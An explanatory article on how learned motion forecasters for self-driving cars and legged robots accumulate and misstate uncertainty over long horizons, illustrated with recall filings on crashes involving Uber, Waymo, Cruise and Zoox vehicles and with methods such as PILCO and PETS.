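# Uncertainty in long-horizon motion forecasts for self-driving cars and robots

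## How a learned model forecasts motion, and what its uncertainty means

A self-driving car has to brake before the gap ahead closes, and a walking robot has to place its foot before putting weight on it, so both need software that forecasts motion. The software must predict the machine's own position and speed from its present state and a planned series of commands. It must also predict where others, such as a cyclist, an oncoming van or a pedestrian at the curb, will be over the next few seconds. Engineers long built the models for both by hand, using the equations of mechanics and simple rules such as "keeps its present speed". Learned models, mostly neural networks fitted to recorded motion, now do much of this forecasting because they can capture effects for which nobody has good equations, such as the drag on a drone or the habits of drivers at a roundabout.

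When a model forecasts a robot's own motion, the planner supplies the commands, so only the machine's response is uncertain. A model forecasting an oncoming van doesn't know what the driver will do, and the driver may react to the self-driving car. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that pulls onto a street only once an approaching vehicle has begun to turn off it. Forecasting the two vehicles separately misses how the first car's motion depends on the other's.

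A *dynamics model* forecasts motion by predicting the next state of a system from its current state and the action taken. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, the state is a list of 45 numbers (the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of 12 joints), and the action is a set of 12 joint targets that the controller sends 50 times a second. A single state often leaves out relevant information, such as a command that the motors have received but not yet carried out. A *recurrent model* therefore keeps an internal memory from step to step, so its predictions depend on the history. The network in *Robotic World Model* (2025) takes in the last 32 states of ANYmal D before making a prediction.

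One step of that robot lasts 20 milliseconds, which is too short for planning. To look further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next input and runs the model again. This kind of forecast is called a *rollout*, and its *horizon* is how far ahead it reaches, in steps or seconds. Some traffic forecasting models also work this way, while others predict the whole future path at once. Predicting the whole path at once avoids the feedback, but the model still has to estimate how wrong the far end of the path may be.

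Forecast horizons typically run from under a second to about eight seconds. The dataset of Ettinger and colleagues, released by the robotaxi company Waymo, requires forecasts of 8 s at ten positions a second, or 80 steps; four older datasets required 3 to 6 s. *RetroMotion* (2025) still uses the 8 s task, with 1 s of past motion as input. A car at 50 km/h covers about 110 m in 8 s. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports that the walking controller of the robot ANYmal D learns in rollouts of 100 steps, or 2 s. A forecast must cover enough seconds to be useful for avoiding a collision, but each additional step gives the model another chance to make an error.

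### How errors grow along a rollout

Every prediction in a rollout is slightly off, so the second step starts from a state that the real system never occupied and adds its own error. The resulting growth in forecast error is called *compounding error*.

Suppose the model is never wrong by more than e in a single step, and that it stretches differences by at most a factor L: two states that start a distance d apart are at most L·d apart one step later. Let the forecast be off by E after some number of steps. At the next step the model turns that gap into one of at most L·E, and a new one-step error of at most e comes on top. Starting from zero and repeating this for H steps gives e + e·L + e·L² and so on up to e·L^(H−1), which adds up to

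error after H steps ≤ e·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply e·H when L is exactly 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for systems with randomness in them as well, measuring error as the average distance by which one would have to shift the forecast probabilities to match the true ones. In their version L is the smaller of two stretch factors, the model's and the real system's. They also showed that for deterministic linear models the bound is tight, meaning that the worst case can really happen.

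With a one-step error e of 0.1 m and a stretch factor L of 0.95, the forecast error can never exceed 2 m, however long the rollout. Over a horizon H of 80 steps, it can reach 8 m if L is 1 and 97 m if L is 1.05. Halving e only halves these figures, so over a long horizon L matters far more than the one-step accuracy that most tests measure.

The bound requires e to hold in every state the rollout might visit, but engineers measure e as an average over recorded data. Once a rollout drifts away from that data, the one-step error can be much larger than the measured one, and the bound no longer applies.

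In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) ran experiments to find out why prediction errors compound. They built an artificial linear system with three state variables and one adjustable number that set its stability. Disturbances die out when this number is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. They trained ordinary one-step networks on 100 trajectories at each setting and rolled them out. In the stable systems, the error soon settled at a constant level. Near 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors grew so fast that plotting them became impractical. Other factors mattered less. Adding random noise to the system, or going from 3 state variables to 81 at the same stability, raised the error without making it grow faster. The choice of network did make a difference, but the best network varied from one simulated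 robot to another.

The conclusion that the system's own dynamics dominate is what one would expect from the bound. Lambert and colleagues add that in most cases the leveling off came when the forecasts were already useless for control. Their finding about networks covered models that learn to predict one step at a time, and in later work the model's design and training matter more. When Singh trained the ANYmal D network one step ahead rather than on its own 8-step rollouts, its error was lower at one step but 2.6 times as large at 2 s.

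*SkyJEPA* (2026) provides similar evidence for small drones. Its recurrent model of a quadrotor compresses the last half second of motion into a *latent state*, a compact internal code, rolls that code forward at 20 steps a second, and only then translates the codes into positions and angles. To isolate the effect of compounding errors, Rao, Zhang and colleagues divided a model's error at a given step of a free rollout, where it runs on its own predictions, by its error at the same step when given the true past states. After 60 steps, or 3 s, this ratio was about 2.4 for a network that predicts physical states directly and 1.4 for theirs. Mean position error in their tests fell from 8.80 m to 1.43 m.

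In Rao and colleagues' own comparisons, most of the improvement came from physics that the network did not have to learn. With an ordinary network as translator, the latent model still had a mean error of 5.56 m. Using a translator with the equations of rigid-body motion built in cut the error to 1.43 m, and a rival latent model with the same translator reached 1.53 m. Rao and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work and do not estimate how wrong a given rollout may be, so a planner that uses the model gets a better path on average but no warning when a path is bad.

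### Two kinds of uncertainty over 80 steps

Surveys such as *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a forecast. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the system itself, such as a gust of wind or a driver who has not yet decided whether to go. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned and, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, can be reduced with more data. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in San Francisco and then meets snow in Boston. Snow is *out of distribution* for that car, meaning unlike the data its model was trained on. Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by *ensemble disagreement*, the spread between the predictions of several separately trained models.

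The distinction hardly matters over one step but becomes very important over 80. For example, in a forecast of another car's position along its lane 8 s ahead, at 10 steps a second, an error of 0.1 m can enter in three different ways.

| Source of the error | After 1 s | After 4 s | After 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of 0.1 m at every step | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 0.9 m |
| Constant bias of 0.1 m at every step | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 8.0 m |
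| Initial error of 0.1 m, stretched by 5% per step | 0.2 m | 0.7 m | 5.0 m |

Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. The square root of 80 is about 8.9, so 80 errors of 0.1 m typically add up to about 0.9 m. A bias of 0.1 m per step accumulates in full. It is equivalent to misjudging the other car's speed by 1 m/s, which produces an error of 8 m after 8 s. In the last row, the model makes no further errors after the first, but any difference doubles about every 1.4 s. This might happen where arriving slightly earlier decides which car goes first. This growing error is the smallest of the three at 1 s, but by 8 s it is more than five times as large as the error from independent noise.

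A test one step ahead would find an error of about 0.1 m in all three cases. If the software assumes that each step adds an independent error of that size, it will state a standard deviation of 0.9 m for 8 s ahead, and a 90% interval of about 1.5 m either way. But if the error is a bias, the other car will be 8 m from the forecast position, which is almost two car lengths and nearly nine stated standard deviations. The forecast is overconfident by a factor of the square root of the number of steps, so the overconfidence grows with the horizon.

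For years, this mistake was standard practice in forecasting with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a learned model that assigns probabilities to whole functions, and so to whole candidate laws of motion. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* that the established ways of forecasting many steps ahead with such a model treat its error at each step as independent of its error at the step before. But if the model has the law of motion wrong, it is wrong in much the same way at neighboring states. The paper illustrates this with a system that keeps 95% of its value at each step and receives an unknown offset plus some noise. In one version the offset is drawn at random once and stays fixed, and in the other it is redrawn at every step. Across 20,000 simulated trajectories, the fixed offset produced a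 much wider spread. In the long run, the spread due to the offset is 20 times the offset's standard deviation in the first version and 3.2 times in the second. Both versions give identical predictions one step ahead, so one-step tests cannot distinguish them.

Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, also judged that earlier work had incorrectly included the independence assumption. The assumption is appealing partly because it reduces computing time. According to Hewing and colleagues, computing time grows with the cube of the horizon for the exact alternative, but only in proportion to the horizon under independence.

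*SJEPA* (2026) describes a remedy for a latent model. Each rollout uses a single law of motion, drawn from those the data allow, and redraws only the system's own noise at each step. Repeating this many times gives a set of futures whose spread reflects both uncertainty about the law of motion and the system's own noise.

That bundle indicates how wrong the forecast may be, but it is a poor measure of how random the world is. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) shows rollouts that accumulate model error and so look steadily more random than the real system. A controller trained inside such rollouts prepares for randomness that the real system doesn't have. Overconfidence is the greater danger when the forecast has to support a safety claim, but underconfidence is also a problem, because a cautious planner that predicts possible collisions everywhere will not move.

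### When a stated uncertainty is right

Checking a stated uncertainty takes many forecasts and their outcomes, because even a correct 90% interval misses one time in ten. The share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals is the *coverage*. A forecaster has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. *Sharpness* is how narrow the intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, so narrower intervals are better only if the forecasts stay calibrated.

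A simulation of weather forecasting shows why calibration alone is not enough. Each day, the simulation draws a number that represents the current state of the atmosphere, and the day's outcome scatters around it. One forecaster knows that number, while another ignores it and issues the long-run average distribution every day. Both pass the usual calibration test, but the second forecaster's intervals are about 40% wider. The equivalent in driving would be to forecast the same distribution for every car, based on the positions that cars in general reach after 8 s. That forecast would have perfect coverage but would be useless to a planner.

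Another of their examples is more worrying for safety. A head forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One always aims too high, one always aims too low, and one always states too wide a spread. Every forecast is flawed, but the pooled record looks almost perfectly calibrated because the errors offset one another. Similarly, a motion forecaster could show 90% coverage overall while being too cautious on empty highways and overconfident at junctions. Coverage figures therefore need to be broken down by situation and by horizon. *SJEPA* advises checking one-step and multi-step calibration separately, because a model that passes the first check can fail the second.

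The *log score* measures calibration and sharpness together in a single number. It is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that it is hard to game because it is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating exactly what it believes. In the 80-step example, a bell-shaped forecast with a standard deviation of 0.9 m scores about 41 when the outcome is 8 m away. A forecast that allowed for a persistent bias, with a standard deviation of 8 m, scores 3.5. If the car had turned up exactly where both forecasts were centered, the narrow one would have scored 0.8 and the wide one 3.0. The score therefore penalizes unneeded caution slightly and misplaced confidence heavily.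 Because it combines calibration and sharpness, a poor score does not show whether the intervals were too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place, so coverage and sharpness are still worth reporting.

All these measures describe performance on the data used to compute them. Rudner and Toner stress that nothing guarantees calibration on inputs that differ meaningfully from the training data. A planner makes such inputs more likely because it compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best forecast. Wang and colleagues note that this can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A forecaster with 90% coverage on recorded drives may therefore have lower coverage on the plans the car chooses.

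The phrase "90% coverage" is also ambiguous when the forecast is a path. It can mean that 90% of outcomes at each single time lie inside the region for that time, or that 90% of whole trajectories stay inside their regions from start to finish. A planner needs the second kind of coverage to steer around the region for 8 s. If each of 80 steps has 90% coverage and misses are independent, the chance that an entire trajectory stays inside is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. If the error is instead a constant bias of unknown size, and the intervals correctly widen in proportion to time, a trajectory that is inside at the first step is inside at every step, so the two kinds of coverage are equal. Real forecasts fall somewhere between these cases, so coverage at single times is not enough to determine coverage of the path.

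Requiring 99.875% coverage at each of the 80 times ensures at least 90% for the whole path, whatever the pattern of misses, but makes bell-curve intervals about twice as wide. Another option is to reduce each trajectory to one number, such as its largest deviation from the forecast, and calibrate that. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes this kind of reduction as a popular way to check forecasts of many quantities at once. *Conformal prediction*, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to build regions with a guaranteed coverage rate, can use the same reduction.

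An uncertainty estimate can rank errors well without sizing them well. It ranks them well if it is larger where the forecast turns out worse, and sizes them well if its values are right in meters or degrees. For the ANYmal D model, Singh found that ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect) with the true rollout error at 100 steps. Yet only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one stated standard deviation, where a calibrated bell curve would contain 68%. For the same model at step 368, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports overconfidence by a factor of 39.7.

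Ranking forecasts by uncertainty is enough for a planner to prefer the more predictable of two routes, or for a training program to keep a controller away from states poorly covered by the model's training data. Setting a following distance requires an error estimate in meters, which a ranking doesn't provide. Persistent error makes the model understate its uncertainty by more as the horizon grows, so multiplying every stated uncertainty by the same constant won't correct the estimates. A constant fitted at half a second will be too small at eight seconds.

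## Self-driving car collisions in which the forecast was wrong

A company that finds a safety defect in its self-driving software must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It must do so even if it owns every affected car and has already updated them all. In four such filings, from 2022 to 2025, the company traced a collision to a wrong forecast of another vehicle's motion. These filings describe what the car did when it acted on the wrong forecast, whereas coverage figures from recorded drives show only how often a forecaster misses.

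The companies wrote the short filings themselves and did not disclose the forecasting model's architecture in any of them, so a reader can't tell whether the model was a recurrent network, whether it predicted step by step, or how it estimated its own uncertainty. The filings are therefore evidence of what a forecast must handle on public roads, but not of how recurrent networks fail. The record of an earlier, fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is much fuller. In the five cases, the software failed on objects unlike ordinary traffic, on a partly hidden vehicle, and on situations where it gave too much weight to one of two plausible futures.

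### Unfamiliar objects

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record from the car's data.

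Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It gave vehicles and bicyclists a goal, such as following their lane, and generated several possible paths from that goal and the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had located it before). It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. The table lists how the software classified the woman and what path it forecast for her.

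| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
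| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing from left to right, but until the last moment the software never forecast that she would enter the car's lane. Each time it changed her classification, it had only one position for her and no velocity, so it usually forecast that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and forecast that she would travel along the lane, at right angles to her real path. It could forecast a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

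The software detected an emergency 1.2 s before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms. After that second, braking within the software's limits could not prevent the collision, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

A correct forecast could have prevented the crash even if it had come well after the first detection. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, which stops a car from 44.6 mph in about 42 m. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 s before the collision.

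The software in effect assumed that an object it had just reclassified was stationary, which was overconfident because the object's velocity was unknown. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.5 m, about the width of a lane, in 2.5 s, so a forecast that allowed for walking in any direction would have reached into the car's lane in time.

Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and presumably most of the unidentified objects it passed stayed still. A high probability for "stationary" could therefore have been right on average and still badly wrong for an object whose classification kept changing. The changes were a sign of uncertainty, but the software discarded the evidence of movement when they occurred.

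Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past locations when its classification changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash's sensor data through the new version in simulation. The new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact, forecast that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 s before that time. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping past locations contributed.

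The forecast was one of several failures. The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber's setup also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was active. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

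On December 11, 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit an even more unusual object, a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the middle turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

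Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong forecast of the pickup's motion but does not give the forecast. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it traveled in a different direction from the one it pointed. Ordinary cars move roughly in the direction they point, or straight back. A model that has learned this pattern could forecast that a pickup at such an angle would move out of the lane, though this is an inference from the filing.

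No one was injured, and neither Waymo car was carrying passengers. The recall covered 444 vehicles, which received new software between December 20, 2023, and January 12, 2024. Waymo didn't disclose what the update changed.

The second collision suggests that the error was systematic. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mispredicts how an object will move, the next car probably will too. A safety calculation that treats their errors as independent will therefore underestimate the risk.

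Good coverage in ordinary traffic would have been very weak evidence that a model could forecast this pickup's motion. If such vehicles account for one forecast in 100,000, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of coverage. A high estimate of epistemic uncertainty would have given the planner a reason to keep the car farther back. But an ensemble produces a high estimate only when its models disagree, and networks trained on the same ordinary traffic may all predict that the pickup will go in the direction it is facing.

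Comparing recent forecasts with the pickup's actual movements might have been more reliable. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, so each Waymo car probably had the pickup in view for several seconds. If the forecast from one second earlier showed the pickup leaving the lane, but the pickup was still in it, the software could have detected the error without any information about towing.

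### A hidden part

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, came up behind a San Francisco city bus that was pulling out of a stop. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car's sensors detected both sections at first. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and shortly afterwards the bus began to slow.

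The software forecast that the bus's hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear section would follow it. The rear section was in view the whole time and was slowing down. The car braked too late and ran into the bus. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the fault occurs only if the software first detects both sections, the rear then completely hides the front, and the bus slows down close to the car within a few seconds. The recall covered 300 vehicles, all of which had new software by March 25, two days after the collision.

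Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* puts the impact speed at about 10 mph, reports no injuries and calls the bus's behavior "reasonable and predictable". The forecast was wrong because the software modeled the bus as a vehicle that could bend. A simpler model that treated the bus as a single box would have used only the visible rear section and detected that it was slowing.

Once the front section disappeared from view, the software was in effect rolling its motion forecast forward with no new observations to correct it. If the software predicts constant speed and the bus brakes at 2 m/s², the forecast is off by 4 m after 2 s and 9 m after 3 s.

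A calibrated estimate would have helped more clearly in this case than in the other four. The stated uncertainty about the hidden front section should have grown the longer it stayed out of sight, while the sensors continued to measure the rear section directly. Standard methods for combining two estimates give more weight to the more certain one, so with calibrated uncertainties, the measured slowing of the rear section would have outweighed the guess about the front.

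Driving many miles would not necessarily have exposed the fault. Cruise reported that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind, but it had introduced the fault in a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash. Only miles driven after that release, behind an articulated bus and under the three conditions, tested for the fault.

### Two plausible futures

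On June 3, 2022, another Cruise car in San Francisco was making an unprotected left turn, a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was traveling at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software forecast that this car would turn right, directly into the path of the Cruise car. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped in the intersection. The oncoming car then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

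Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* that the crash injured two people. NBC San Diego described the injuries as minor. Cruise temporarily barred its cars from unprotected left turns and updated the software on July 6. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) covered 80 vehicles.

Cruise defended the decision to brake, saying the software had to choose between two risks and chose the one with less potential for a serious collision before the other car suddenly changed direction. It also cited a police report that found the other driver most at fault. But Cruise determined that the updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision, so there were more options than the two it described.

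The oncoming car's lane suggested that it would turn right, but its speed made a turn less likely. A right turn at a city corner might have a radius of 12 m, and a car that can corner at 0.7 g can take such a turn at about 20 mph. The oncoming car was traveling at 40 mph, so it would have had to lose half its speed before turning. A forecast that gave weight to both cues would have kept a substantial probability on each possibility.

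Better probabilities may not have changed the decision to brake. By the time the Cruise car was in the intersection, stopping risked a collision if the other car went straight, and continuing risked one if it turned. Even if both were equally likely, stopping may have been the better choice, because a front-end collision is likely to be worse than a blow to the rear side. A calibrated forecast would have been more useful a second or two earlier, when the Cruise car could still have waited before turning, which would have been safe whether the other car turned or went straight.

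Cruise said this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. That record is a poor test of the forecast, because few of those turns are likely to have involved a speeding car in a turn lane.

The most recent of the four filings concerns a collision in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. A car was slowly pulling out of a driveway towards the lane of an unoccupied robotaxi operated by Zoox. The software forecast that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane and planned a path accordingly, but the car stopped. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi braked hard but still struck the car, which was in the shoulder lane. No one was injured. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covered 270 vehicles, which received new software on April 16 and 17.

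The forecast had the other car entering the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi may have steered for the space it expected that car to leave. This is only a plausible reading, since Zoox didn't describe the planned path. It illustrates that always assuming the other driver will do the more aggressive thing, though it seems cautious, doesn't make a planner safe.

Zoox attributed the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction". Of the three companies, only Zoox blamed the stated confidence as well as the forecast. A forecast can be wrong without being overconfident. If the software had given a 60% chance that the car would pull out and a 40% chance that it would stop, its top prediction would still have been wrong, but there would have been good reason for the planner to prepare for both.

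How much confidence is too much depends on how much worse a collision is than an unnecessary slowdown. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad, and slowing down early avoids it, then slowing down is better unless the chance of the other car stopping is below 1 in 1,000. The car pulling out is the most likely outcome whether a forecast gives it 99.95% or 90%, but the first forecast favors keeping speed and the second favors slowing down. Confidence as high as 99.95% is also hard to justify with data. Even showing that the chance of stopping is below 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 3,000 comparable encounters with no stops.

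One collision can't show that a forecaster is miscalibrated, but Zoox also ran simulations and concluded that the fault occurred only above 40 mph.

Zoox didn't explain this threshold, but stopping distance is a likely reason for it. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², a car needs 1.6 s and 9 m to stop from 25 mph, and 2.6 s and 23 m from 40 mph. A faster robotaxi has less time to see whether the other car stops before it must commit to a plan, so its forecast must be right over a longer horizon. If so, the forecast may have been just as overconfident below 40 mph, but the robotaxi still had time to correct its plan. Two days after the collision, Zoox resumed driverless operations, but as a stopgap only where maximum speeds were below 40 mph.

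### Braking for collisions that were not coming

Braking for every possible danger can itself lead to collisions, and Zoox and Cruise have both issued recalls because their cars braked too readily. On April 28, 2024, a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox test car and moved across from its left side to its right. Zoox reported that the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard. The motorcycle ran into the back of the car. The regulator NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox had updated all affected cars by November 7, 2024, and filed the recall the following March.

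Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up close behind. Cruise listed three possible reasons: a wrong forecast of the follower's path, degraded sensor readings, and mistaken reactions to something ahead. It identified eight collisions that may have been related. NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise disputed NHTSA's conclusion but filed the recall to close the investigation.

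Widening every stated uncertainty would therefore have reduced one kind of collision but risked causing more of another. To avoid both, the forecast needs wide uncertainty for the creeping car and narrow uncertainty for the motorcycle that is going to pass.

The stated reasons for the prominent recalls of 2026 were problems other than wrong forecasts. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that may not detect heavy smoke.

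Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (August 2026) comes closer to Zoox's wording about confidence. It covers 223 test cars that could move into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle already there. Avride, which tests self-driving cars with a human operator on board, wrote that its software could "execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The company blamed the car's own maneuvers and didn't mention a wrong forecast of the other vehicle. Its remedy restricts when the car may change lanes and adds a collision warning for the operator.

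## Ways to carry uncertainty through a long forecast

Several published methods turn uncertainty about the next tenth of a second into uncertainty about the next several seconds. They differ mainly in what the software passes from one step to the next, which can be a bell curve, a set of sampled states, or a single best guess with the uncertainty added afterwards. Some methods instead forecast later times directly, without intermediate steps. The choice of method affects how long a planner waits for a forecast and whether the stated intervals reflect errors that persist from step to step.

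### One bell curve per step

In 2011 Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced PILCO, a program that learns a robot's controller from very little data. Its dynamics model is a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a variance for the next state when the current state is known exactly. After the first step the current state is uncertain, and the distribution of the next state is no longer Gaussian. PILCO therefore uses *moment matching*, which *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes in detail. It computes the exact mean and covariance of this distribution, then uses a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the input to the next step. A variant uses a linear approximation of the model's mean prediction, which takes less computation but makes the moments inexact.

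PILCO then adds up the expected cost over the whole forecast, adjusts the controller to lower it, runs the new controller on the robot and retrains the model on the results. Moment matching uses no random draws, so the forecast changes smoothly when the controller changes. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) counts this as an advantage over sampling, because the search for a better controller gets stuck less often. PILCO learned to swing up a pole on a moving cart with less than 20 seconds of practice, according to *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018).

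Moment matching can give a poor forecast even though the same survey calls it the best approximation with a single peak. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a car will be 20 m further on in a few seconds and a 5% chance that it will not have moved. Moment matching gives the correct mean (19 m) and standard deviation (4.4 m), but a bell curve with those values puts the chance that the car stays put at about 1 in 150,000 instead of 1 in 20. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the 90% interval is too wide, running from 6 m behind the car's current position to 26 m ahead of it. The forecast's most likely position is then 10 m ahead, where the car won't be in either case.

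Moment matching also tends to lose track of errors that persist from step to step. The bell curve for the next state doesn't record which law of motion led there, so the following step treats the model's error as independent of earlier errors. Hewing and colleagues criticized this assumption, which makes long forecasts too narrow.

Gaussian processes require a lot of computation when the state has many dimensions. *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* (Look, Kandemir et al., 2023) extends moment matching to neural networks. Each weight in its network has a mean and a variance, which represent epistemic uncertainty, and the network also outputs a variance for the system's own noise. The method computes a mean and a covariance layer by layer, using a formula for each kind of layer, and then carries them forward to the next time step.

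The method can either use a new set of weights at every step (*local* weights) or keep one set for the whole rollout (*global* weights). Because global weights stay fixed, the method must also track how the state varies together with each weight. The computing time per step grows with the cube of the layer width for local weights and with at least the fourth power for global ones.

On recordings of a person's movements from 50 sensors, the local version had a log score of 62.0 and used about as much computation as 24 random samples. The same model run with random samples scored 74.7. The global version scored 67.3 and had not finished training after 120 hours.

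Look and colleagues found no clear winner between local and global weights in cases where both finished training. But in one of their two tests on moving systems, a simulation with a single state variable, they scored the learned law of motion only one step ahead, so the test could not have shown the difference that matters over a long horizon. They recommend more work on global weights, partly because local weights mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at every step, making the two kinds impossible to separate afterwards.

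### Many sampled futures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) represents the forecast with samples instead of a bell curve. Its method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), trains several networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among the networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

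PETS starts a forecast with many copies of the current state, called particles. At each step, a network takes each particle's state and predicts a bell curve over its possible next states, and PETS draws the next state at random from that curve. PETS doesn't fit a single bell curve to all the particles, so they can split into separate groups, one for each mode.

The planner tries out many action sequences in this way, as *Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes, and chooses its next action by the expected reward over the steps ahead. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much practice as one leading method that learns without a dynamics model, and 1/125 as much as another. But planning takes a lot of computing time. Comparing 100 plans with 20 particles each over 80 steps takes 160,000 network evaluations.

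PETS has two versions. In TS1, each particle repeatedly switches to a newly drawn network, while in TS∞ it keeps the same one throughout the forecast. *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning using deep Gaussian processes* (2020) tested both.

Suppose five networks agree on everything except the speed of another car, and their errors are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s. If each particle keeps its network for 8 s, the particles end up in five groups spread over 16 m, with a standard deviation of 5.7 m. If each particle switches to a randomly chosen network ten times a second, the errors mostly cancel and the standard deviation is 0.6 m. After the first tenth of a second, the standard deviation is 0.07 m in both cases.

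Only TS∞ keeps a misjudged speed misjudged for the whole forecast. A trained network does not change during a forecast, so switching between networks would be right for a different kind of error, one that changed at random every tenth of a second. The same choice exists for Gaussian processes. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) draws one complete law of motion for each rollout and uses it from start to finish. It compares this method with moment matching on PILCO's cart and pole.

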